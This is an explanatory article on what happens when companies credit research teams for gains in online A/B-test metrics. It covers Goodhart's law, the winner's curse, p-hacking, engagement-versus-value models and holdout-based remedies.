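# What happens when research teams are rewarded by online product metrics instead of model quality

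## What does it mean to reward a research team by online metrics?

An online product metric is a number that a company computes from its live users' behaviour, such as clicks, time spent, return visits or thumbs-up ratings. Companies that run search engines, chatbots and recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees) use these metrics to decide which model changes to release. Many also use them to judge the people who made the changes. For example, a team whose new model raised return visits by 1% can cite that increase as an achievement.

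Most online metrics measure engagement, which is how much people use or react to a product, regardless of what they think of it afterwards. Model quality is how well a model does its job, such as answering correctly or recommending what people value. Engagement and model quality often rise together because people tend to come back to a product that serves them well. Rewarding teams by online metrics makes sense only as long as the two rise together.

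### From idea to launch

A hypothetical team working on a chatbot wants the model to end every answer with a suggested next question, hoping people will find more uses for the product. The team trains a new version and first evaluates it offline, which means testing it without live users. The new version works through a fixed set of tasks, and hired raters compare its answers with those of the current version. This is quick, and no customer sees a bad answer. But offline scores can be a poor guide to what live users will do, so a version that passes goes on to a live test. Researchers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, describe online and offline measurement as the two main ways to judge search quality and say they need both.

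The live test is an A/B test. The company's software randomly assigns a small share of users to the current version (the control) or the new one (the treatment), and keeps each person in the same group across visits. It logs what people do and computes the same metrics for both groups.

After a week or two, the analysts first check whether the experiment ran properly. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of mistakes from thousands of experiments at Microsoft, recommends counting the users in each group. If the software should have split people evenly and did not, something has probably skewed the groups, and the results are usually worthless. The analysts look at the metrics that decide the launch only after this check. Most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment and use a handful for that decision.

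If the main metric rises by a statistically significant amount and nothing important gets worse, the company releases the new version to everybody. It doesn't have to apply this rule mechanically. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a handbook on A/B testing, advises managers to weigh the experiment alongside surveys and the cost of maintaining the new code.

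The same measurement determines the team's credit. The team counts the gain toward its half-yearly goals, and its members cite the figure in performance reviews and promotion cases. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), of Microsoft, write in *Measuring Metrics* that companies commonly set goals for teams based on their contribution to a key metric. Their example is a search engine whose crawling, ranking and spelling-correction teams are each responsible for part of the overall improvement in a score called NDCG. That score usually comes from raters' judgements of search results, so companies also divide targets among teams when the metric isn't an online one.

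The closest description for live experiments is *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, by Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026) of Meta. They call it common industry practice to launch a change when its result is significant and to reward the experimenter in proportion to the measured effect. They and the Microsoft researchers work at companies that run thousands of experiments a year, but neither group provides survey data, so it is unclear how many firms tie pay or promotion this closely to test results.

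### What an A/B test measures

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Both groups have roughly the same mix of heavy and light users, and a public holiday or a rival's launch affects both alike. Any difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the new version. Statisticians call the change the new version causes in a metric its treatment effect. A test only estimates this effect, because the result also depends on who happens to land in each group and what they happen to do that week.

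Suppose the chatbot company puts 10,000 users in each group and counts how many return in the following week. In the control group 4,000 return, or 40.0%. In the treatment group 4,150 return, or 41.5%. The estimated treatment effect is 1.5 percentage points. How far such an estimate typically falls from the truth by luck is its standard error, which for two proportions is

√(0.400 × 0.600 / 10,000 + 0.415 × 0.585 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0069,

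or 0.69 percentage points.

By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the new version had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. Here the threshold is 1.96 × 0.69, or about 1.4 points, so the estimate of 1.5 is significant. By the same standard, the data are compatible with true effects from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. The company thus has fair evidence that the change raised the return rate, but little evidence of how large the increase was.

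Some changes that do nothing will also pass a significance test. If the company's teams test 1,000 such changes, about 25 will show a significant gain and about 25 a significant loss. Larger tests give more precise estimates, but halving the standard error takes four times as many users. Even the largest platforms run short of users to test on, because many teams compete for the same traffic and effects of a fraction of a percent matter to a big site.

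### Proxies, guardrails and long-term outcomes

A two-week test cannot show whether people will still use the chatbot next year or be better informed for having used it. Metrics for these long-term outcomes, such as the share of subscribers who renew after a year, come too late for the launch decision. Companies therefore rely on proxy metrics, such as the weekly return rate in the example, which can be measured quickly and stand in for outcomes that are slow or hard to measure.

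Choosing a main metric is difficult. Kohavi and colleagues want one that changes within a week or two, is sensitive enough to distinguish two versions, and predicts progress toward long-term goals. Profit fails the last requirement, since a company can increase it this month by raising prices and lose customers later. Revenue has the same weakness for a search engine, where filling the page with ads would bring in money but drive users away. Bing therefore uses a weighted combination of revenue and measures of user experience, including the number of sessions per user.

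A guardrail metric is one that a launch must not worsen beyond a set limit. It does not have to show whether the change succeeded. Page load time is usually a guardrail metric on Bing and on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that almost any new feature slows a page a little, so small slowdowns are acceptable but large ones generally are not.

Even a simple technical metric can mislead. In one MSN experiment, the new version opened links in a new browser tab, and the average load time of the home page rose by 8.32%, although the page had not become slower. Users in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory, and these fast reloads lowered their average. Users with the new version still had the home page open in its old tab, so they did not reload it. An analyst who took the higher average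 as a slowdown would have blocked the feature by mistake.

User behaviour can also enter a model's training directly. Engineers collect ratings or reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so this feedback shapes what the chatbot learns as well as which version the company launches.

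### Why companies adopted the practice

The case for live tests is strong, partly because the alternatives perform badly. Companies hold plenty of data on their users, but correlations in it can be misleading. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, where people who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less. A randomised test removes this kind of confusion because the company, not the user, decides who gets the new feature.

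Expert judgement does poorly too. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve, and in products already tuned for years, such as Bing and Google, the success rate on some measures is 10–20%. Experts also overlook good ideas. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested moving the first line of an advertisement's text into its headline. The suggestion sat in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

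Companies also use tests to settle arguments. Without them, the decision tends to follow what practitioners call the HiPPO, the highest-paid person's opinion. A junior engineer with a good test result can overrule a vice-president, because the evidence comes from people using the product under ordinary conditions. Once a company trusts such tests to choose between products, it can easily start using them to choose between teams. This looks fairer than relying on a manager's impression, and it gives every team a reason to work on what the company says it wants.

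### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Rewarding a team by a metric gives its members a stake in the number. The best-known warning about this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

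At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", as Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) restate his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. He had no deep theory behind it and meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line", according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog. A second problem, according to the same account, is that authorities who have set a target also want to show that they met it.

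The version most people quote is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion, apparently before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the test.

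*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's law from Goodhart's. Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric, whereas Goodhart noticed that a statistical relationship stops supporting predictions once the rules change. Both apply to a product team, and neither requires dishonesty. A team can sincerely believe in its suggested questions and still, with each launch, move closer to choosing whatever raises the return rate.

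### Estimated gain, true gain and purpose

The chatbot team's credit of 1.5 points can be wrong in two unrelated ways.

One is the gap between the estimated gain and the true gain on the metric. Soumalias and colleagues write the true effect of a change as μ and treat the estimate as a random draw from a bell curve centred on μ with variance σ²/b, where σ² measures how much individual users vary and b is the number of users in the test. Such estimates are right on average, but they become biased when a company keeps only the significant ones. Suppose the suggested questions really raise the return rate by 0.5 points. In a test with 10,000 users per group, an estimate has to reach about 1.36 points to be significant, so any result that leads to a launch overstates the gain at least two and a half times. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can happen without misconduct, but a team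 that receives credit for estimates has a reason to run the kinds of test that produce estimates that are high by chance.

The other is the gap between the metric and the product's purpose. Suppose the true effect is 1.5 points. People may be returning because the suggested questions led them to something useful, or because the chatbot only half answered their first question. Both would produce the same return rate, and a test with a hundred times as many users would measure the effect more precisely without showing which reason was behind it.

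Dmitriev and Wu describe a simple search metric that counts a query as successful if the user clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. Somebody who searches for the time in Rome and reads it at the top of the results page clicks nothing, so the metric counts the query as a failure. If the search engine made this metric its goal, a team that added more direct answers would help users but lower its own score. To find out which past experiments had been good for users, the Bing group used a panel of specialists, who reviewed each experiment with its owners and also looked at user studies and feedback. This was slow and expensive, but the group could not rely on the existing metrics, or even on whether the company had launched the change.

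Fixing one gap can leave the other in place. A company can measure each gain again on a holdout, a group of users who played no part in the launch decision. That corrects the inflated 1.5 to something near the true 0.5, but the team still gets credit for the half point even if the extra visits did nobody any good. A better metric doesn't remove the inflation, because the company still estimates it from a finite number of users and still picks the winners. The mathematical model that Soumalias and colleagues use covers only the inflation, since it assumes that the platform values nothing but the true effect on the metric. Bing checked for both problems in its advertising experiment. It repeated the test several times over a long period to check that the 12% was real, and it tracked user-experience metrics separately because repeating the test could not show whether the longer headlines were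 good for the people searching.

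## Why does a useful metric stop tracking quality once people optimise for it?

The gap between a metric and a product's purpose tends to matter more as teams work harder to improve the metric. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. At a chatbot company, the regulator is management, the goal is to serve users well, and the metric might be the share of users who return each week.

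### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus noise. If a team tries many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest return rate, that version probably gives useful answers, but it probably also has a lot of whatever else brings people back, such as a chatty tone. It is therefore less useful than its return rate suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

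Extremal Goodhart happens when a metric is pushed beyond the range in which its link to the goal has been observed. Suppose the company has only ever sent users one or two reminders a week, and those who got two came back more often and were happier. A team that sends twenty is extrapolating from that range. The company may have fitted a straight line to a curve because the annoyance of a second reminder was too small to notice. Or a different relationship may take over at some point, such as when users start switching notifications off. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp and often comes with little warning.

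Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People tend to save answers they found useful, but if the team makes the app save every answer automatically, the number of saved answers rises without the answers getting any better. The chatbot's suggested questions may be a subtler case. A good answer can bring people back by making them curious, but a suggested question that makes them curious will bring them back after a bad answer too.

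Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Website owners who learn that a search engine ranks pages by clicks will write headlines that attract clicks. A company's own staff can distort a metric in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant represent a reward by adding the regulator's metric to the person's existing goals. They call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A rewarded product team that simply tries more versions and keeps the top scorer increases the regressional and extremal effects.

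These categories overlap, and a forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, disputes two of them. It argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't resemble what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart described a relationship that broke down, whereas the regressional effect appears even if the relationship stays the same. In that case, a company usually still gains by following the metric, but less than it thinks.

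### A worked example

Suppose a team has 100 possible changes. Each one's true effect on the metric is M = V + E, where V is its effect on value to users and E is its effect on engagement unrelated to value. The team knows every M exactly, so it doesn't overestimate any of them because of noisy tests. V and E follow bell curves with mean zero, and V has variance 1. The team launches the change with the highest M.

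The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For a change with a given M, the average value is

V = M × (Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var E + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of V and E. It is negative if changes that add empty engagement tend to reduce value, as half-answered questions would.

| Variance of E | Covariance of V and E | Variance of M | M of the winner | V of the winner |
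|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.9 |

In the first case, half of the measured gain is real. In the second, only a fifth is real, so the team gets credit for a bigger gain while delivering less value. In the third, the winning change makes the product worse.

M follows the same bell curve and has the same winning score in the first and third cases, so the company couldn't tell from any amount of data on M whether users had gained 1.8 or lost 0.9.

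*Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayesian reasoning to counter the regressional effect. Here that means discounting each score by the share that is probably noise, so in the first case the company would halve every gain. This would correct the team's credit, but the same change would still win because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

The winner becomes harmful once the covariance falls below minus the variance of V. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same share for extreme values of M. With normal distributions, the goal keeps rising as the metric rises, even though the correlation between the two approaches zero among the top scorers. They call this benign. But they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and metric, which rules out the third case. In a mature product, where most changes may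 barely affect value, that assumption could easily fail.

### Heavy-tailed error

Bell curves are also a mild assumption because they make extreme values very rare, whereas under a power law a few values are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much the result of optimising a metric depends on this difference. Like the worked example, the paper's model treats the metric as the goal plus an error, and in most of the paper's results the error is independent of the goal.

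When the goal and the metric's error both follow bell curves, the correlation between metric and goal among top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If instead the goal has an upper limit, as the quality of an answer presumably does, and the error follows a power law, selecting harder on the metric helps at first and later does harm. With extreme selection, the expected value of the goal drops back to that of a random pick.

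This is because a score far above anything the goal could produce must be almost entirely error, and a bad option is about as likely as a good one to have an error that large. Some of the worst options even score highest. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a high minimum do so on average by an amount proportional to that minimum, so the bad options that pass tend to exceed the threshold by more.

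El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one should be in this setting. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can backfire. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. The team with 100 changes selects roughly the top 1%, and doing that safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the first case of the worked example, the correlation is only 0.71, yet the winner is still worth 1.8. The tail of the error can therefore matter more than the correlation, which is what a company is likely to check. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, however, the metric becomes a better guide among top scorers.

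El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user drifts towards liking whatever they have already seen. The metric underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest metric score scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think the simulation is too simple to be compelling evidence.

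Their result also depends on the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example in which large errors occur with low values of the goal. In that case, selecting for the metric drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Nobody yet knows which of these cases describes real product changes, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails in practice as future work.

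### Across users and across changes

A metric can correlate strongly with value across a company's users and still be harmful to optimise. People who get the most out of a chatbot also tend to use it the most, but a change that raises usage won't necessarily raise value. Earlier work from Netflix, discussed in *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), gives clickbait as an example. People who click more also buy more, but a misleading headline increases clicks and reduces purchases.

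Medicine has studied this problem for decades, because drug trials often use a quick surrogate measure in place of survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those with no detectable cancer left after treatment later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on clearing the cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (uncertainty range 0 to 25%).

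Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such a mismatch, and each has a plausible counterpart in a product:

- The treatment may affect the outcome by some other path. Suggested questions could bring users back and also distract them from what they came to do.
- A third factor may drive both measures. A student with exams coming up uses a chatbot more and benefits more.
- People may react to the surrogate. Doctors treat patients more aggressively after a poor result, much as a company may offer discounts to users whose activity falls, and this can erase the difference in the final outcome.

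In the worst case, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome itself worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that was approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

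A chain of proxies adds to the risk. Manheim notes that tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, but tall people tend to be less well coordinated. Similarly, clicks may correlate with longer sessions, and longer sessions with renewals, even if clicks don't correlate with renewals. *PROXIMA* (2026), which presents a method for scoring proxies, points out that even a proxy that works overall can give the opposite signal for some groups of users, such as newcomers.

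User data can still be useful. Buyse and colleagues examined a second breast-cancer setting in which the surrogate worked at both levels and explained 85% of the variation in treatment effects on survival. Provenzano studied 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. He estimated each experiment's effect on a quick metric using half of the customers and on a slow business metric using the other half, so that shared random noise could not make the two effects agree. He then ranked 69 candidate metrics by how well the two effects agreed. The ranking resembled one based on customer-level association, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. This is evidence against treating the clickbait pattern as a general rule. But the result is weak evidence about whether customers were better off, because only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on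 the slow metric was real, and that metric was itself a business outcome.

### Users who act against their own preferences

Companies usually assume that people's behaviour shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens to a well-meaning platform when this assumption is false. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips that the guests wish they could stop eating, though refilling an empty salad bowl would be right.

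In their model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the considered self's preferences count as the user's own. The platform shows one item after another. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Every item also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

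expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term on each line covers the items the user wants to see, and the second covers the items the user keeps viewing afterwards on impulse.

Take v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0. The user sees two items and gets a utility of 4. If the platform finds content that holds the user's real interest longer, raising q to 0.75, sessions double to four items and utility doubles to 8. If it instead makes the content more moreish, raising p to two thirds with q still at 0.5, sessions also double to four items, but utility falls to 2. An A/B test on session length would show the same gain in both cases.

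If the platform keeps raising p, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 0.8. At that point the user sees six items and gains nothing from the visit. If p goes any higher, the user expects to lose by visiting and stays away. Engagement would therefore climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey".

They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. Otherwise the most engaging content can be worse for users, either because it is more moreish or because it holds their interest longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without any impulsiveness, as when a series of long instructional videos replaces a short one.

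The model assumes that users know how much they get from a visit on average and stay away if it isn't worth it. The number of visits is therefore more informative than their length, because the considered self decides whether to come. This advantage would weaken if people returned out of habit, which the model leaves out.

### Users who choose well

Engagement can fail to track value even when people always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows a user two items per visit. The user takes the better one, or neither if doing something else is better. A popular item is worth the same moderate amount, V, to everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, so its average worth across all users is zero, the same as doing something else. If p is 1%, a niche item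 is worth 99 to each user who likes it. A random term makes choices vary from visit to visit.

Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks an item, and utility is the value of the user's choices. Both discount later visits by a factor δ per visit, which is close to 1 for a patient platform. The platform doesn't know which users are enthusiasts and can find out only by showing niche items.

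Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement always shows everyone two popular items. With V = 1, users pick something on 84% of visits under this policy. Swapping one popular item for a niche one lowers this to 76% for most people. It could raise an enthusiast's engagement from 84% to almost 100%, but there are too few enthusiasts to offset the loss. Engagement also ignores the value of each choice, so a choice worth 99 counts the same as one worth 1.

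The proposed alternative, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. After each visit, the software updates the probability that the user is an enthusiast. If the probability falls below its starting value, the user sees only popular items from then on, while enthusiasts continue to see niche items. One visit is usually enough to tell the two groups apart, because enthusiasts hardly ever pass over the niche item and other users pick it only 9% of the time. By the model's formulas, an ordinary user sees the mixed pair about 1.1 times on average, and the experiment reduces the total number of choices each user makes on the platform by about a tenth of one choice.

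| Discount factor δ | Engagement, PEAR against popular items only | Utility, PEAR against popular items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A team judged on first visits alone would see the 10.6% loss and probably drop the idea. For a patient platform, the loss nearly disappears, while the gain in utility stays above 50%.

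The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that each enthusiast values niche items more the fewer enthusiasts there are. Nearly all of the gain goes to enthusiasts, and together they add a full unit per visit to the average, however rare they become. If there were a limit to how much anyone could enjoy a niche item, the average gain would shrink as enthusiasts became rarer. The model also has only one niche. A platform that had to try out hundreds of niches on every user would lose much more to exploration.

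Besbes and colleagues relaxed some other assumptions in simulations. The platform did not know in advance how much people liked either type. It showed mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then showed whichever type the user had picked more often. A patient platform again gained a lot of utility while giving up little engagement, as long as niche items appealed to few enough people.

### What a reward does to effort

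A company that rewards a metric also changes how its staff divide their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account. One of its examples is paying teachers based on test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics feared teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

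In the model a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer chooses how much to pay per unit of measured performance. The best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour spent on the return rate is worth 3 to the company but takes half an hour from checking facts, which is worth 8 an hour. The result is 3 − (8 × ½) = −1, so the company should offer no bonus.

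In the full formula, noise in the metric reduces the size of the best bonus, because workers dislike risky pay, but it cannot change whether that bonus should be positive or negative. More precise A/B tests would therefore justify stronger rewards only where the measured work is worth more than the work it displaces.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not how much care the builder takes. They prove that a fixed wage is the best contract if the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, and the job is worthless without any care. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so a better measure of timeliness would not help.

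The conclusion depends on people doing some good work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for researchers who care about their models. It also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on factual accuracy makes it easier to raise the return rate, the ratio turns negative and the best bonus goes up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from other trades. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows how strongly a research team responds to credit for improving a metric.

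## What does a team do when it is credited with measured gains?

A team credited with measured gains can earn that credit by improving the metric or by running tests that come out high by chance. If it chooses what to test and on how many users, it can raise its credit without raising the metric. Researchers at Meta and at Amazon both published analyses of this problem in October 2026.

### The reward to noise

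Suppose a team tests a change that has no effect, and the estimate of its effect has standard error s. In 2.5% of such tests, the estimate clears the launch threshold of 1.96s by luck, and the company credits the team with the estimated gain. Estimates that clear the threshold average 2.34s, so the expected credit per test is 0.025 × 2.34s, or about 0.058s. The company subtracts nothing for tests that fall short, so they don't offset the credit from lucky results.

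For a change with a true effect μ, Soumalias and colleagues give the general formula

expected credit = μ × P(launch) + s × φ(1.96 − μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The first term is what the company really gains on average, and the second is a reward for noise, which is always positive. The table applies the formula to the earlier chatbot test, whose standard error was 0.69 percentage points.

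| True effect (points) | Chance of launch | Average estimate if launched | Expected credit | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4% | 1.6 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.0 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 99% | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.97 |

A change with a true gain of half a point launches about one time in nine, and the team then gets credit for 1.7 points on average, more than three times the true gain. Even the harmful change earns a little credit on average. When the true gain is three points, the winner's curse almost disappears because nearly every estimate clears the threshold. The inflation is therefore worst when effects are small compared with the standard error, which is common in products a company has tuned for years.

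The team can get far more credit from noise by splitting its users among many tests. Suppose a test on all its users has a standard error of 0.1% of the metric. Testing one useless change this way gives the team an expected credit of 0.0058%. If the team instead splits the same users among tests of 100 useless changes, each test has a hundredth of the users and ten times the standard error, 1%. The expected credit is then 0.058% per test and 5.8% in total, a thousand times as much as before, though the true gain is still zero. Typically, two or three of the changes launch, each with a claimed gain of about 2.3%.

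Nobody has to plan this. A team may simply notice that many quick tests bring more praise than a few long ones.

### Stopping early and false discoveries

Teams can also exploit noise by choosing when to end a test. If they check the results as they come in and stop at the first significant one, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks, a useless change has about a 19% chance of appearing significant at some point, instead of 5% with a single check. Stopping early also inflates the credit for each win, because with half the planned users, an estimate must be 1.4 times as large to reach significance.

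Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for p-hacking in 2,101 commercial experiments on Optimizely, a platform that sells A/B testing software. In a later version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), they estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among experiments stopped this way, the share of significant results with no true effect rose from 33% to 40%. Assuming that experimenters who think they have a winner stop looking for a better one, they also estimated that a false discovery means missing an improvement of 1.95%, which is larger than about three quarters of the effects they observed.

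The 73% figure is uncertain, because *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about the same research, gives 57%. The experiments also predate Optimizely's safeguards against such mistakes. The study doesn't establish why people stopped early. Some may have wanted credit for a win, but others may not have known that repeated checks make the usual significance test invalid.

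False discoveries are common even apart from early stopping, because so many changes have no effect. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly null. Null effects made up 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level, and 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level.

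Out of 1,000 effects, 700 are null, and about 35 of those will appear significant at the 5% level. If the remaining 300 produce between 105 and 160 significant results, false discoveries make up the estimated 18% to 25% of all significant results. Berman and Van den Bulte attribute these high rates mainly to the number of null effects rather than to tests that were too small. Larger tests would therefore have limited benefit, because they detect more of the real effects but don't reduce the 35 false ones.

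### Adding up a year's gains

Many companies measure a group's contribution over a year by adding up the estimated gains from its launches. Because the sum covers only launched changes, the winner's curse biases it upward, and adding more launches doesn't average the bias away. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addressed this bias in the total effect of launched features at Airbnb. Asked about the Airbnb work, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommended a multilevel model in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. Such a model estimates all the effects together and shrinks the noisy estimates towards the average.

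In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied shrinkage to engagement results from tests that Amazon ran in 2023. The shrunken estimates for launched changes added up to only 41% of the raw total. Two product groups had nearly equal raw gains, at 7.0% and 7.3% of the raw total, but after shrinkage their gains were 2.0% and 4.2% of that total. A company that set budgets by raw gains would have funded the two groups about equally, although one had probably contributed twice as much.

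The 41% is an estimate, because nobody measured the true total independently. It depends on how much true effects vary and on the assumption that they follow a bell curve. It also assumes that gains add up, which may be wrong if two features interact. In Kessler's simulations, shrinkage reduced the bias except when the company underestimated the variance of true effects by a factor of more than four.

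### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

A team can offset a demand for stronger evidence before a launch by testing more changes. At the 1% significance level, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, and the expected credit for a useless change falls to about a quarter of its previous value. The team can make up for this by testing about 250 useless changes instead of 100.

Soumalias and colleagues generalise this argument with a game. A team divides a fixed number of users, B, among tests of possible changes, and the company launches every change whose estimated effect is significantly positive. The team wants to maximise the sum of the estimated effects of launched changes, while the company wants to maximise the sum of their true effects. The team already knows the true effect of each change and how much individual users vary, so if it tests a useless change, it does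 so deliberately.

They prove that for any significance threshold and any number of users B, there is a set of possible changes for which the team delivers nothing, even though the company could have gained an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, one change has a large benefit M, and B others have no effect and very noisy results. The company would like the team to test the good change on everyone. But a useless change tested on b users earns expected credit proportional to 1/√b, so the team earns the most from the useless changes by testing each on one user. If their results are noisy enough, moving even one user to the good change loses the team more credit than it gains. A stricter threshold reduces the credit for noise but never to zero, so with enough noise the team still prefers the useless changes.

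This is a worst case. No real company would launch a feature after testing it on one person, and changes judged by the same metric usually have similar variation between users. The proof therefore shows only that a company can't rely on a threshold alone to remove the conflict, and thresholds may still be useful in practice.

### Measuring the winners again

A more reliable remedy is sample splitting, which uses separate data for the launch decision and the team's credit. The company reserves part of the test's users, say 20%, as a holdout and uses the other 80% to decide whether to launch. It then credits the team with the gain estimated from the holdout.

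This aligns the team's interests with the company's. Luck in the first sample affects whether a change launches but not the second estimate, which is right on average. The expected credit for a change is therefore its true effect multiplied by its chance of launch, which equals the company's expected gain. A hundred useless changes now earn zero credit on average. Because the expected credit equals the company's expected gain however the team divides its users, the division that is best for the team is also best for the company.

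The drawback is a smaller sample for the launch decision. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, at the usual threshold, a company that reserves 20% of its users loses at most 20% of the best value it could have achieved. Each additional user raises a good change's chance of launch by less than the one before, so losing a fifth of the users reduces that chance by at most a fifth. In the chatbot example with a true effect of half a point, the chance falls from 10.8% to 9.5%.

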